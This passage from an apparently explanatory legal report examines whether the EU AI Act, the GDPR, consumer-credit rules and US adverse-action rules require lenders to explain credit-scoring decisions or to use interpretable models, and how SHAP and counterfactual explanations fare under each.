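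Article 86 of the AI Act probably adds little for borrowers. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces it for credit scoring. It should matter more for decisions such as hiring. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) records that an amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that the regulation postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 depends on the same category of systems, so job applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

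Researchers have started to rank explanation methods by how well they might meet the AI Act. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's requirements into criteria for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and marks each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. One of its authors, a legal expert, grouped the requirements. Such a ranking could help a company choose a method, but it would not bind a court.

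Unlike the European rules, the US rule does not require a lender to explain how a factor counted, but its official comment forbids leaving out a principal factor. The SHAP list with independent filling could therefore supply acceptable reasons, namely the missed payment and the debt. The list with the late fee could not, because the lender never scored the fee. The counterfactual about debt would also fail as a statement of reasons, because it omits a principal factor. An explanation that a European court might find sufficient could therefore break the US rule. The rule remains in force, although the consumer bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025.

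### Does any of these laws require an interpretable model?

None of the four rules requires a lender to use a particular kind of model, and none contains the ban that Rudin proposes. The AI Act does require developers to make high-risk systems transparent, but Górski reads the relevant articles as a duty to the organisation that uses the system, so that its staff can interpret the output. They don't entitle the applicant to a readable model.

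The GDPR may still push lenders towards inherently interpretable models. The Court of Justice held that complex calculations do not relieve a company of its duty to explain. A bank that can't truthfully describe how its model used a person's data therefore risks breaking the law every time it refuses someone, and an interpretable model is the simplest way to avoid that risk. The change might be small for some banks, because research cited by Górski shows that banks already tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. But they value interpretability mainly for their own developers, and those using logistic regression would still have to explain its coefficients in terms a customer can follow.

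Bordt and colleagues think lawmakers have to decide how much discretion to leave to the company. If lawmakers want to leave none, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to forbid opaque models and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained ones, which they admit could impede innovation. They expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict. A bank could still search many equally accurate scorecards for the one whose reasons look best. It would then have to use that scorecard for every application, whereas a bank with an opaque model can change its explanations without changing any decisions.
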